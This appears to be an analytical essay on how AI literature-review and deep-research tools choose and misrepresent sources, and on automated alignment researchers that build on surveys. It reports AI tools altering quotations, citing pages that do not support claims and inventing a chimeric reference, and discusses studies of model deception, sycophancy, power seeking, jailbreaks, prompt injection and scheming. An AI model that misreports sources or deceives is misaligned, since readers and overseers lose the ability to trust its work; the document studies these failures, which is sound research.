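Claude cited all 18 substantial articles, but it cited 79 of the 102 articles in the collection, and a random choice of 79 would have included about 14 substantial ones. Codex was more selective. It cited 27 articles, of which 13 were substantial, while a random choice of 27 would have included about five. Codex's list is better for a reader with time for only 27 articles, because 27 picked at random from Claude's would include only about six substantial ones, but Claude's is still better for a reader who wants to be sure that nothing important is missing.

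Citing an article that mentions the plume only in passing is sometimes justified, because two of the ten themes were about how meteorologists have used the term, and a passing misuse is evidence of that. But a long list of references gives readers little help in deciding what to read. According to *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), one sign that an author relied too much on a language model is that everything in the review seems equally important. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that papers written with AI help cite more references, on more varied topics, than other recent papers, and cautions that a wider search does not guarantee a better selection.

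Codex's shorter list also had a bias. Four of the five substantial articles it missed were from 2020 or later.

Reviewer A clearly preferred Claude, while Reviewer B scored all three tools within 0.14 points of one another, with Codex slightly ahead. The two reviewers gave the same score in only 24% of cases. Both found the syntheses largely accurate but short on insight. The lack of insight may be partly due to the instructions, which penalised unsupported statements and did not ask for interpretation. The test covered one topic with one run per tool, so the ranking could easily change.

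### Real references, altered details

None of the syntheses contained an invented reference, but NotebookLM gave incorrect references for both of its direct quotations. It attributed one to a published article when the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript, and it gave the wrong page for the other. In a separate task, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked each tool for a supporting quotation from every article. NotebookLM changed the wording of seven of its 101 quotations, while Claude and Codex changed none.

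One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as do several of the 102 articles. The 1968 paper that first explained the mechanism describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. All three tools had that paper and cited it, so having the primary source was not enough to prevent the mistake. Checking that the references exist would not catch this error, and checking the claim against one of the mistaken articles would make it seem correct.

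All three tools also overstated the level of agreement in the literature, and one wrote of "absolute consensus". All three had instructions not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it.

In the same separate task, the tools had trouble judging how thoroughly an article covered the plume. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but of the 84 articles that mentioned the plume only in passing, Codex labelled 66 as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Claude 34. Codex then cited only 14 of those 84 in its synthesis, so its choice of references was much better than its labels. A system that labels papers by importance and then reads only those it kept may not benefit from that better judgement.

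### Working links and unsupported claims

The weather test had a fixed set of articles. Deep research agents find their own sources on the web, and their citations can fail in more ways. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on questions from a pool of 130. Eleven of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three were open models. Software split each report into sentences, matched them to their citations and made three checks:

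- whether the link opens,
- whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence,
- whether the page supports the facts in the sentence.

A language model made the second and third checks. The team reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand to calibrate the third.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
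| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Readers can miss an unsupported claim when its link leads to a relevant paper, because they tend to check what is easiest. Suppose a report states that a training method stops large models from deceiving their users, and links to a paper that tested the method on one small model. The link works, and the title and abstract are about the right method. A reader has to check the size of the model to notice that the paper does not support the claim.

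The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the answer was uncertain, so the scores in the last column do not mean that half of all claims were false. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence without its own citation. If a paragraph has three sentences and its only reference supports the last, the method could record two failures, although many authors cite this way.

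*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and found higher figures. It checked statements that a model had identified as carrying an explicit citation. The sources supported 79% of these statements in reports from OpenAI's deep research tool and 73% in reports from Google's, leaving more than a fifth without clear support in each case. The questions and models also differed, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

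Allowing more searches made the models' citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two calls to its search tools, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. With up to 150 calls, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. Links still worked and pages were still relevant more than 90% of the time. The team suspects that the models mix up facts when they combine many sources. They tested only two models this way, and newer ones may do better.

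A claim can also pass all three checks and still be false. Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, gives the example of a report that says the Earth is flat and cites a document that says the same. A claim copied accurately from a thin survey would also pass, even if the survey had misreported the original experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

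### Popular papers and missing critics

A review can also mislead by omission. Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026), in *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write twenty reviews about AI in education and asked two specialists to rate them. Some left out essential work. One review of ethics and algorithmic bias cited nothing by Wayne Holmes or Ryan Baker, whose work the raters considered critical to the subject. The review still scored 57 out of 75, which counted as "good".

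This is weak evidence about current systems. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and one of the study's authors works for ResearchPal, which sells a literature-review tool. The model also wrote from papers returned by a search of Semantic Scholar and arXiv. If the search didn't return the missing papers, a better model would have omitted them too.

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared models' citations with those of human authors. It took 1,746 papers from leading language-processing conferences and removed one sentence with citations at a time. Six models saw the surrounding sentences, the paper's title and the section heading, and had to write a replacement sentence and suggest as many references as the original had. Another model then labelled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

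Human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19% of the time, and the six models between 11% and 17%. When the human sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a supporting one 13% to 31% of the time. In one example, the human authors had cited a paper reporting that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. In its place, GPT-5.1 cited a paper suggesting that models can acquire this ability.

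Part of the difference may come from the task. The neighbouring sentences alone do not reveal that the missing sentence disagrees with the cited work, so a neutral or supportive sentence is a sensible guess. Liu and colleagues did not measure the size of this effect by asking people to fill the same gaps. Giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract barely changed the result, and live web search did not help either. In a sample where a third of the human sentences were contrasting, about 10% of GPT-5.1's sentences were contrasting with search and 11% without it.

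The models also favoured well-known work. The papers they cited in support of a claim had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those human authors chose for that purpose. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, but there the models chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human authors did. Some of this age gap was unavoidable, because the test papers appeared after the models' training data ended. But when the team looked only at works from before 2024, the models' preference for older work was still strongest in contrasting citations.

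Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with under 2% for the models. A model may therefore be better than a human author at bringing up useful work from outside the author's own circle.

These results come from models citing mostly from memory, and the test with live search measured only tone. A system that searches well might choose less famous papers. If the bias toward famous papers persists, a review of safety research could cite a popular paper reporting that a safeguard works, omit a recent, little-known one reporting that it fails, and still look well supported.

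A preference for popular papers would help thin surveys mainly on new topics, where the original experiments have few citations yet.

### Do these systems rely on surveys?

Only one study appears to have directly observed deep research tools relying on surveys where primary sources exist. In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) asked tools from OpenAI and Google to report on language technology for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. They concluded that the tools "mostly rely on survey papers and summarized contents" instead of taking information from the original source.

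The observation is useful, but it rests on six reports from early versions of the tools, rated by the researchers themselves, who do not say how many of the citations were to surveys. The task also made surveys an obvious choice, because the team had built its questions from three published surveys, one per country. The page that best matched each question may well have been a survey. A question about one particular translation system might have led the tools to the original paper.

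Something similar happened in *ReportBench*, which also derives its questions from published surveys. Li and colleagues told the models to use only papers from before a cut-off date, but some models still found the survey behind the question, so the team had to add an instruction not to cite it. Models can evidently find a survey that closely fits a question, but this does not show how often they use one for questions not derived from a survey.

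*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states that AI agents increasingly rely on surveys as a main source of knowledge. The paper gives this as a reason for building its own survey writer but offers no figures to support it. The claim may be true, since a developer can give an agent a survey to start from, but that would be the developer's choice and not the agent's preference.

Wheeler (2025), in *Deep research and open access*, sorted the 77 citations in one Gemini report on the mental health of police officers. They comprised 49 peer-reviewed papers, 23 reports and five web pages. For ten of the papers, the tool had probably seen only the abstract. Wheeler did not separate reviews from original studies, so the count does not show how many of the 49 papers, if any, were reviews.

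*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked three chatbots 20 clinical questions, told them to support their answers with primary studies, and compared their citations with the studies included in recent Cochrane reviews. The average answer cited 39% of those studies (63% for ChatGPT, 37% for Claude and 17% for Gemini), so asking for primary studies was not enough, on average, to get most of them. These figures do not show whether the chatbots cited reviews in place of the missing studies or cited fewer papers overall.

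A team could measure the preference for surveys directly by giving several tools 100 questions about AI safety and labeling every citation as a survey or a primary source. Reviews make up about 8% of arXiv's computer science papers, but human authors cite them more often than that share would predict. If 30% of the tools' citations went to surveys, a fairer baseline than 8% would be the share in specialists' answers to the same questions. The team would also need to separate citations for specific results from those that only give background.

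### Why a survey does well in a text search

There are good reasons to expect search tools to favour surveys. Keyword search scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains and how rare those words are. Suppose someone searches for work on detecting deception in language models with probes, interrogation or monitoring. An experiment on probes would match only some of these words, while a survey could match all of them. Search engines usually correct for length, because long documents would otherwise match too many queries. The correction matters less when a tool searches only titles and abstracts, because a survey's abstract is about as long as any other paper's.

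Many newer tools use embeddings to compare the meaning of a question with that of a paper. This method should favour surveys only when the question is broad, so the bias toward surveys is likely to be worst at the start of a project, when a system runs general searches to get an overview of the field.

Surveys are also easier than experimental papers for a model to quote or rephrase in support of a claim. An experimental paper may spread one result over a table, a graph and two paragraphs of conditions, while a survey may put the method, the result and the reference into one short sentence. That sentence is easy to use partly because it leaves out the conditions.

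Access to papers can matter too. In a separate part of the weather test, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five tools to find the 102 articles themselves. The best found 42, and together they found 57. With a university library login, Codex went from 42 to 82 articles and Claude Code from 15 to 79, partly because the login opened websites that had blocked them. A tool that cannot open an original paper may still be able to read a free survey that describes it. Access should matter less in AI safety, where most papers are free to read.

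There is better evidence that searching for a field's name misses primary sources. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of how language models judge research ideas, found that a keyword search for code generation returned only a small fraction of the papers cited in leading surveys of the subject. The search missed most of them because much of the work a field builds on does not use the field's name.

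None of these findings shows how high surveys rank in search results or how often a model chooses a survey over the primary source. A simple test would record where surveys and primary sources appear in search results for the same set of questions, then compare reports written with and without the surveys.

### Published surveys as answer keys

Surveys also influence these systems through the benchmarks that developers use to improve them. Scoring a machine-written review automatically requires an answer key, and many benchmarks use the reference list of a published survey.

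For *ReportBench*, Li and colleagues began with 678 surveys from arXiv and chose 100. A language model read each one and wrote a question to which that survey would be the ideal answer. The tool under test answers the question with a report, and software compares the report's references with the survey's:

precision = references in both lists / references in the report

recall = references in both lists / references in the survey

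*SurveyEval* (2025), another benchmark, uses the same two measures and combines them into one score.

Reports from OpenAI's tool had about ten references on average and a precision of 38.5%, so about four of the ten matched the survey's references. Recall was 3.3%, but the average survey had 153 references, so even ten correct choices would give a recall of only 6.5%. Google's tool cited about 32 works with a precision of 14.5%, and its recall was only slightly higher, at 3.6%. Li and colleagues sensibly treat recall as the less important measure.

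A less obvious problem with precision is that it treats the survey's choices as correct. Suppose a thin survey lists many near-identical papers on a safeguard but omits the one careful experiment in which the safeguard failed. A report would then get higher precision by citing the near-identical papers than by citing that experiment. If developers train a system to raise its precision, they teach it to select papers as the thin survey did.

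The scoring may also reward copying from other surveys. *ReportBench* forbids citing the survey behind the question, but not a different survey of the same topic. Lin and colleagues found that recent surveys on similar topics shared more than 60% of their references. If that held here, a system could copy ten references at random from an earlier survey, without reading them, and expect a precision of about 60%, well above the 38.5% that OpenAI's tool achieved. The real figure would vary by topic. Nobody seems to have tried this, but the benchmark's makers could easily check.

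The benchmark developers try to choose good surveys, but their methods differ. Li and colleagues wanted only peer-reviewed surveys, which they identified by searching arXiv's comments field for "published" or "accepted". Authors fill in that field themselves, and a workshop paper could pass. *SurGE* (2025) instead had two annotators approve each of its 205 arXiv surveys. They judged citation impact, coverage, structure and the quality of the references, but did not require peer review. They spent an average of ten minutes on each paper, which is enough to reject an obviously bad survey but not to discover what a plausible one has left out. Using citation impact as a criterion also biases the answer key toward popular work.

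*SurveyG* (2025) probably has the best answer key of the three. For ten of *SurGE*'s topics, specialists chose the surveys and then picked out the foundational, methodological and recent works that a good survey should include. This corrects for padding in the surveys' reference lists, and it could correct for omissions if the specialists looked beyond those lists. But it takes expert time, so it is harder to do for hundreds of topics.

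Some benchmarks also reward resemblance to a human survey in other ways. *SurveyGen* (2025) compares wording, key points and section structure, and *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) includes two standard measures of word overlap. A generated survey that divides up the subject better than the human one could lose marks for doing so. *SurveyBench* avoids some of this by testing whether a survey contains the answers to quiz questions about its subject. It found that machine-written surveys were well organised but weaker than human ones on technical detail and reasoning.

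### Automatic survey writers

Many of these benchmarks test automatic survey writers, which search for papers, plan an outline and produce a complete survey. Yang and colleagues say earlier systems mostly worked from abstracts and handled each paper separately, and they designed DeepSurvey to do better. DeepSurvey follows citations in both directions from an initial set of papers, reads the full texts and takes notes on methods, assumptions and limitations. It then groups the papers, compares them within and between groups and examines their published code. Each section of the survey may draw only on the papers assigned to it, and the system checks the section's citations against those papers.

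Yang and colleagues compared DeepSurvey with four earlier systems. A language model scored the content and judged whether the citations supported the claims. The measures in the last two columns are often called "citation recall" and "citation precision", but they do not compare the citations with a human survey's reference list.

| System | Content score out of 10 | Claims supported by their citations | Citations relevant to their claims |
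|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurvey | 8.34 | 63% | 57% |
| SurveyForge | 8.07 | 50% | 42% |
| AutoSurvey | 7.96 | 44% | 34% |
| SurveyX | 6.99 | 19% | 13% |
| LiRA | 5.69 | 44% | 23% |

DeepSurvey did best on every measure in the table, but by its own reported figures, more than a third of its claims lacked support. The content scores only partly reflect this lack of support. AutoSurvey scored within 0.4 points of DeepSurvey, although its citations supported fewer than half of its claims. SurveyX got the highest score for staying on topic, although its citations supported less than a fifth of its claims. The same model wrote and judged the surveys, which could have inflated the scores, but DeepSurvey still ranked first with other judges.

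The team also gave an AI agent eight hours to improve a type of neural network that solves physics equations. The agent had either no literature or a single survey, which was written by humans, SurveyForge or DeepSurvey. With DeepSurvey's survey, it reached an error of 1.5%, compared with 3.8% for the best published method. It did not beat that method in any other condition. The agent's record shows that it used the survey's explanations of why each technique works and when it applies.

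This is one of the few experiments in which the same agent did the same research with different surveys, and it supports the idea that a survey's quality can affect the result. But the test was small, and the system's own makers ran each condition three times and reported only the best run. Luck plays a large part in a best-of-three result, especially since the agent's main advance on one of the equations was a technique it invented because the survey contained none.

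## Automated alignment researchers that begin with a literature review

In the physics experiment by Yang and colleagues, the agent used a survey that somebody else had prepared. Some research systems now write their own. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), describes a system that surveys the literature on a fault in AI models, proposes ways to train it away, and tests them. Because the agents test what they read, the system is a good case for studying whether experiments can make up for poor sources.

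### From survey to trained model

The system works on one alignment failure at a time. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. The models the system tried to fix were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Four "librarian" agents search the web in parallel and write a shared survey. One covers general safety-training methods, and another covers methods for addressing the particular failure being studied. A third covers why the failure arises and how researchers measure it, including the pitfalls of the usual metrics. The fourth covers recent work in neighbouring areas.

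Five research agents then read the survey, search the web again and rank a few candidate methods. Each agent picks one and describes it in a short paper with at least five references before it has any results. The agent then trains the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scores the outcome. The agents share their results on a forum and a leaderboard, and repeat the process for up to 48 hours.

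For each benchmark, or standard test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 out of 1 and the trained one scores 0.7, the method has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve one of them gets zero. The system also rejects methods that significantly damage the model's general abilities.

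For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents' best methods outscored the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed ideas. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human ideas closed 20%, although an appendix to the paper gives 82% for the agents' best method. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents kept the best of about 150 scored attempts. Because the scores are noisy, keeping the best one also favours attempts that scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

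### What the survey records about its sources

The librarians write one entry per method, meant as a short guide to reproducing it. Chen and colleagues print an abridged version of one entry, which a research agent added during the work on sycophancy. It describes a way to stop a model from losing general abilities during training.

| Field | What the example contains |
|---|---|
| Method and category | Training a model on its own answers, guided by a frozen copy of the original model |
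| Relevance | "high" |
| Summary and intuition | Models forget when training moves them far from their original behaviour |
| Core mechanism | The frozen copy scores each word the model produces |
| Reproduction recipe | Ordered steps, with settings such as the learning rate |
| Applicability | Small models that are close to failing the tests of general ability |
| Source | Two preprints and a 2025 publication by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab |

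Appendix B.1, which describes the literature review, has no field or rule for grading a source's reliability. The only grade is for relevance, and a badly designed experiment can be highly relevant. The librarian who covers the pitfalls of metrics may help the agents avoid a misleading benchmark, but that is different from judging whether a paper's evidence is good. Librarians may also leave out papers they distrust, but the entries don't record those judgements.

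The example states that the technique prevents forgetting "far better" than a common alternative, but the printed version has no figures and does not name the models tested. It also merges three sources into one recipe, so a reader cannot tell which source supports which step. One of the human proposals gives more information about a similar technique. It reports that an earlier study raised resistance to sycophancy from 48.9 to about 62 on the same 2-billion-parameter model the researcher was trying to fix, with scores on a knowledge test almost unchanged. An agent could use these figures to judge how much improvement to expect.

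The librarians run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the research agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Unless a research agent opens the original paper, it gets only the details that the weaker model selected.

At least one faulty reference got through the process. The short paper for the best deception method cites "Behavioural Consistency Training" as a 2025 work by Chua and Evans. A human proposal for the same failure uses the same arXiv identifier for a 2024 paper by Chua and others on bias-augmented consistency training, and the identifier dates from March 2024. The agent's version resembles the chimeric references that İlter found in surveys. The error did no visible harm, because the agent described the technique correctly and the resulting method worked. But the automated review that Chen and colleagues describe compares each short paper with its code, not with the works it cites.

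### How much the review helped

Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy work with parts of the system removed to see which ones mattered. They compared the runs by the best result among the first 150 scored methods in each.

| Condition | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 23.3% |
| No shared forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| Literature review, no internet | 29.4% |
| No literature review, no internet | 20.7% |

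With the internet off, the run with a literature review scored 8.7 points higher than the run without one. The full system, which had both the review and the internet, scored only 2.6 points higher than the run with neither, and six points lower than the run with only the review. That six-point gap is more likely to be luck than a sign that web access does harm. Each score comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeat runs of one condition differ by more than the gaps in the table. The results are compatible with a useful review and with one that made no difference.

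The comparison measures how much a written survey adds to what Claude Opus 4.8 learned in training. It does not measure the value of the literature as a whole, and many more runs would not change that. The model was probably trained on much of the older work, which may be why the agents still closed a fifth of the gap without a survey or a search engine.

Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human researcher's idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups performed similarly, but all 60 runs had a survey of published research, most of it presumably written by people. The result therefore suggests that agents with a survey may not need a researcher to choose their starting point, but it does not show that they can do without human ideas.

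### Agents that follow the dominant papers

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, but for each failure most were variations on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature.

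That explanation is plausible, but there are others. The approach may simply have worked best. The agents could see one another's scores and reuse one another's code, so an early success would spread. The half-hour training limit also ruled out most reinforcement learning, which takes longer.

An earlier system shows that agents can converge without a shared survey. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They describe no literature-review phase, yet agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. Chen and colleagues could test how much a survey contributes by classifying the methods from their sycophancy runs with and without the review. If nearly all the agents chose the same approach in both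 sets of runs, the survey was not the main cause of the convergence.

For jailbreaks and for concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from imitating example answers to preference optimisation once it scored better. Results can therefore lead the agents to abandon their first choice, at least when they already know of the alternative.

Giving agents different starting points improved results in only one of the two studies. Wen and colleagues found that assigning each agent its own direction kept the ideas varied and led to faster progress and a better final result. Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents working on jailbreaks a different human idea. They sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety in bits, where 0 means all recent methods belong to one family and 3 means the agents used all eight equally. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5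 for teams that shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the runs every type of team was near 0.4. The varied teams did not get better results either.

The second result comes from more runs, with seven teams of each type, but the tasks were also different. The shared survey may have led the agents to converge again, although neither study tested this. The measure also cannot detect a new kind of method, because the eight families came from the literature and even a method unlike anything published had to be placed in one of them.

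The agents' convergence on one approach matters only if a better one was available. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train a method only if a language model with web search rated it surprising enough compared with earlier work. For power seeking, the winning method matched the ordinary run on the benchmarks and was far safer under Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. For sycophancy, it did better on the benchmarks but worse under Petri. With only one run for each failure, this is weak evidence that the dominant approach to power seeking was not the best available.

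### What experiments can correct

When a thin survey recommends a method that does not work, the error may waste only a little time, because an agent tries the method, sees a low score and moves on. If each of the five agents wasted two attempts on a bad entry, that would use up ten of about 150 methods, or 7% of the run.

The final choice is also safer than the average entry on the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit deception methods from different parts of the ranking, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5, even though it had slightly improved benchmark scores. A method from the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, a difference too small to separate them. The benchmarks were useful for excluding the worst ideas but, in this case, not for choosing among the better half.

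False warnings are more dangerous than false recommendations. If the agents read in an entry that a good method ruins a model's general abilities, they may never try it, and no experiment will expose the mistake. Entries can contain such errors because librarians record both when a method would help and when it would not.

Omissions are equally hard to notice. Another set of sycophancy runs gives a rough idea of how much one could hurt results. Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The agents could use any training data they liked, but they closed at most 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when any method was allowed. Allowing one more technique, in which the model also learns to match a frozen copy of itself, raised the figure to 18.7%. Agents that had never heard of that technique could have tested hundreds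 of datasets without learning what they were missing. An omission is less restrictive than a ban, however, because agents might still remember the missing technique, find it online or invent it.

Experiments also cannot correct a mistaken account of what a benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues chose held-out benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the ones the agents work on. For deception, that mechanism is lying under pressure, which they distinguish from lying on instruction. If a survey described those tests as measuring deception in general, the held-out benchmark would not reveal the error.

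Relying on a single test can be worse. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, and saw scores from only one benchmark. The team closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but the results were −11.9% and 2.0% on two related benchmarks it had not worked on. If a survey had described the first benchmark as sufficient, this failure would have looked like a success.

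The librarians had no such influence, because people chose the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate. That protection would weaken if agents also designed the tests. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build benchmarks for other research agents. Working alone, it produced one so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, and its attempts failed validity checks more often than attempts with human direction. An automated judge also found that one of the agent's benchmarks cited a chapter of a causal inference textbook, but the file the agent had saved was the homepage of a school of public health.

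Many alignment questions have no benchmark, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that errors in research on these questions can be harder to notice.

### Four projects that chose their ideas from pairs of papers

Experiments can correct the literature only if they work. An earlier study, Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), describes four attempts to take a machine-generated idea to a finished paper. The attempts used models from 2025, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude for the experiments.

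Trehan and Chopra started with more than 135 papers, mostly from leading conferences. An agent produced each idea by combining two papers instead of reading a survey, and the team narrowed the ideas down to four. Four automated reviewers assessed the ideas, but only one could search the web. For three of the four projects, the team also consulted researchers who had written the original papers.

| Project | Papers behind the idea | Outcome |
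|---|---|---|
| Agents that cooperate with unfamiliar partners | Two from ICLR 2025 | The agent kept returning to an outdated software library and wrote only a simplified prototype |
| Planning in unpredictable simulated worlds | One from NeurIPS 2023 and a withdrawn ICLR 2024 submission | The agent replaced the proposed method with a simpler one, then tested it on a task that was too easy |
| Simulated worlds built around what a vision model perceives | One from NeurIPS 2024 and one from ICLR 2020 | The system used for comparison performed 95% below its published level |
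| Detecting jailbreaks from inconsistent answers | Two from ACL 2025 | The method failed, and the agents wrote a paper explaining why |

Weak sources do not seem to have caused the three failures. An author consulted about the project based on the withdrawn submission thought the idea filled a real gap, and the project failed because the agent could not carry it out. Good sources did not guarantee good ideas either. In the cooperation project, the agent misread a suggestion for future work. The suggestion was about choosing how to communicate based on public observations or the task, but the agent took it to mean adapting to entirely new partners.

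In one reply, an author of a paper behind the vision project said that replacing the usual training objective in this way was among the first things they had tried. In their experience, such objectives could miss fine details needed to control a robot or a game character. No survey of published work could have included this information. Researchers often leave failed attempts out of their papers, so even a complete and accurate survey can send an agent towards a known dead end.

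Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the jailbreak paper. The paper tested a detector based on the idea that a jailbreak would make a model's safety training conflict with its instructions, so the model would give inconsistent answers when asked the same thing several times. The detector missed 85% to 98% of the attacks, partly because models with strong safety training refused in nearly the same words every time, and the detector treated consistent answers as normal. When the first tests failed, an agent changed the project's aim from building a detector to explaining why it did not work.

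The jailbreak experiment corrected an appealing idea from the literature because it produced usable data. In the vision project, the comparison system received dummy rewards instead of real ones, so the results could not show whether the idea was good. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents working benchmarks and measured starting scores.

Trehan and Chopra write that published reference lists show only the papers that "made the cut", and that knowing which references to ignore may be the more important skill for an agent. A record of the papers an expert opened and rejected, with reasons, would be better training material than another list of cited papers.

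More recent agents are better at the engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) found that agents could do all the programming and experimental work in two case studies. One agent-written paper had 36 references, while the human researchers' paper on the same subject had 69, though a shorter list is not necessarily worse. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the agents in these studies made little scientific progress, and the original researchers rejected both papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three agents across 13 areas of computer science and found that their main weakness was experimental rigour. Outside a carefully prepared setting, an agent's own experiments may therefore be an unreliable check on what it has read.

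### An experiment with planted sources

Chen and colleagues never gave their agents deliberately weak sources, so the effect of source quality on this system is untested. The closest evidence is the physics experiment by Yang and colleagues, whose full results suggest that using a survey can be worse than using none.

| Survey given to the agent | Average error, all four problems | Error on the wave equation | Average error, other three problems |
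|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 46.8% | 1.7% |
| Written by people | 6.5% | 16.3% | 3.2% |
| SurveyForge | 16.3% | 51.0% | 4.7% |
| DeepSurvey | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The agent did worse overall with SurveyForge's survey than with no literature. The wave equation accounts for most of the differences between the averages. On the other three problems, the agent did about as well without a survey as with DeepSurvey's, and better than with the human-written one. Some of this may be chance, since these are best-of-three results. Yang and colleagues planted no errors in the surveys, so the results cannot show what made one survey more useful than another.

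A direct test could reuse the system that Chen and colleagues built. Their records already show which methods tend to fail and which work, so the experimenters would know the right answer in advance. They would prepare five versions of the survey for one alignment failure:

1. The original survey.
2. The original plus ten entries that recommend methods known to fail.
3. The same survey as in version 2, with a reliability grade on every entry.
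4. The original plus false warnings against a method known to work.
5. The original without any entry on that method.

Each planted entry would summarise a short planted paper in the agents' local library. The paper would state that its authors tested only one small model and made no comparisons, but the entry would omit these limitations, as a superficial survey might. An agent could discover them by opening the paper. The experimenters would turn off internet access so that agents could not find a better account elsewhere.

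An agent may already know that a warning is false, so the method in versions 4 and 5 should be one that the model could not have read about during training. A method that the agents invented in the earlier runs would work, if the experimenters first added an entry on it to the original survey.

The main outcome would be the score on the held-out benchmark after 150 methods. The experimenters should also count how many proposals used a planted method, how many failures it took before the agents gave up on it, and how often they opened the planted paper. If bad recommendations lower the score only a little but false warnings and omissions lower it a lot, survey builders should worry less about removing weak papers than about missing good ones. Repeating versions 1 and 2 with agents that have only one benchmark to work on would show whether weak sources do more damage when the tests are also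 weak.

Chance is the main obstacle. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed is

runs per version ≈ 16 × (spread between runs / difference to detect)²

If repeat runs typically varied by 8 points, the experimenters would need about 28 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points at the usual 5% significance level. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one agent at about $4 an hour in model fees, so a run with five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Running all five versions 28 times each would cost about $134,000, not including graphics chips. The experimenters could first pilot a few runs of each version and measure only how often the agents took up planted methods, since every run contains about 150 proposals.

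The instructions should let the agents doubt what they read. *PseudoBench* (2026), which tests whether research agents will produce pseudoscience, gives each agent a claim with supporting evidence and tells it not to check whether the claim is true. This measures how readily agents defend a bad claim when asked. An automated alignment researcher's instructions would normally allow it to check claims, and the planted sources would show whether it does so without a reminder.

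## Why many agreeing papers can be weak evidence of safety

The agents that Chen and colleagues studied could check a doubtful claim against a benchmark, but no benchmark can settle whether a far more capable AI is safe to deploy, because the conclusive test would be to deploy it. Developers will have to infer the answer from many indirect results. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) that this inference could be badly wrong even when every paper behind it is sound.

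### From single papers to a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish whether the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so their argument does not involve sabotage.

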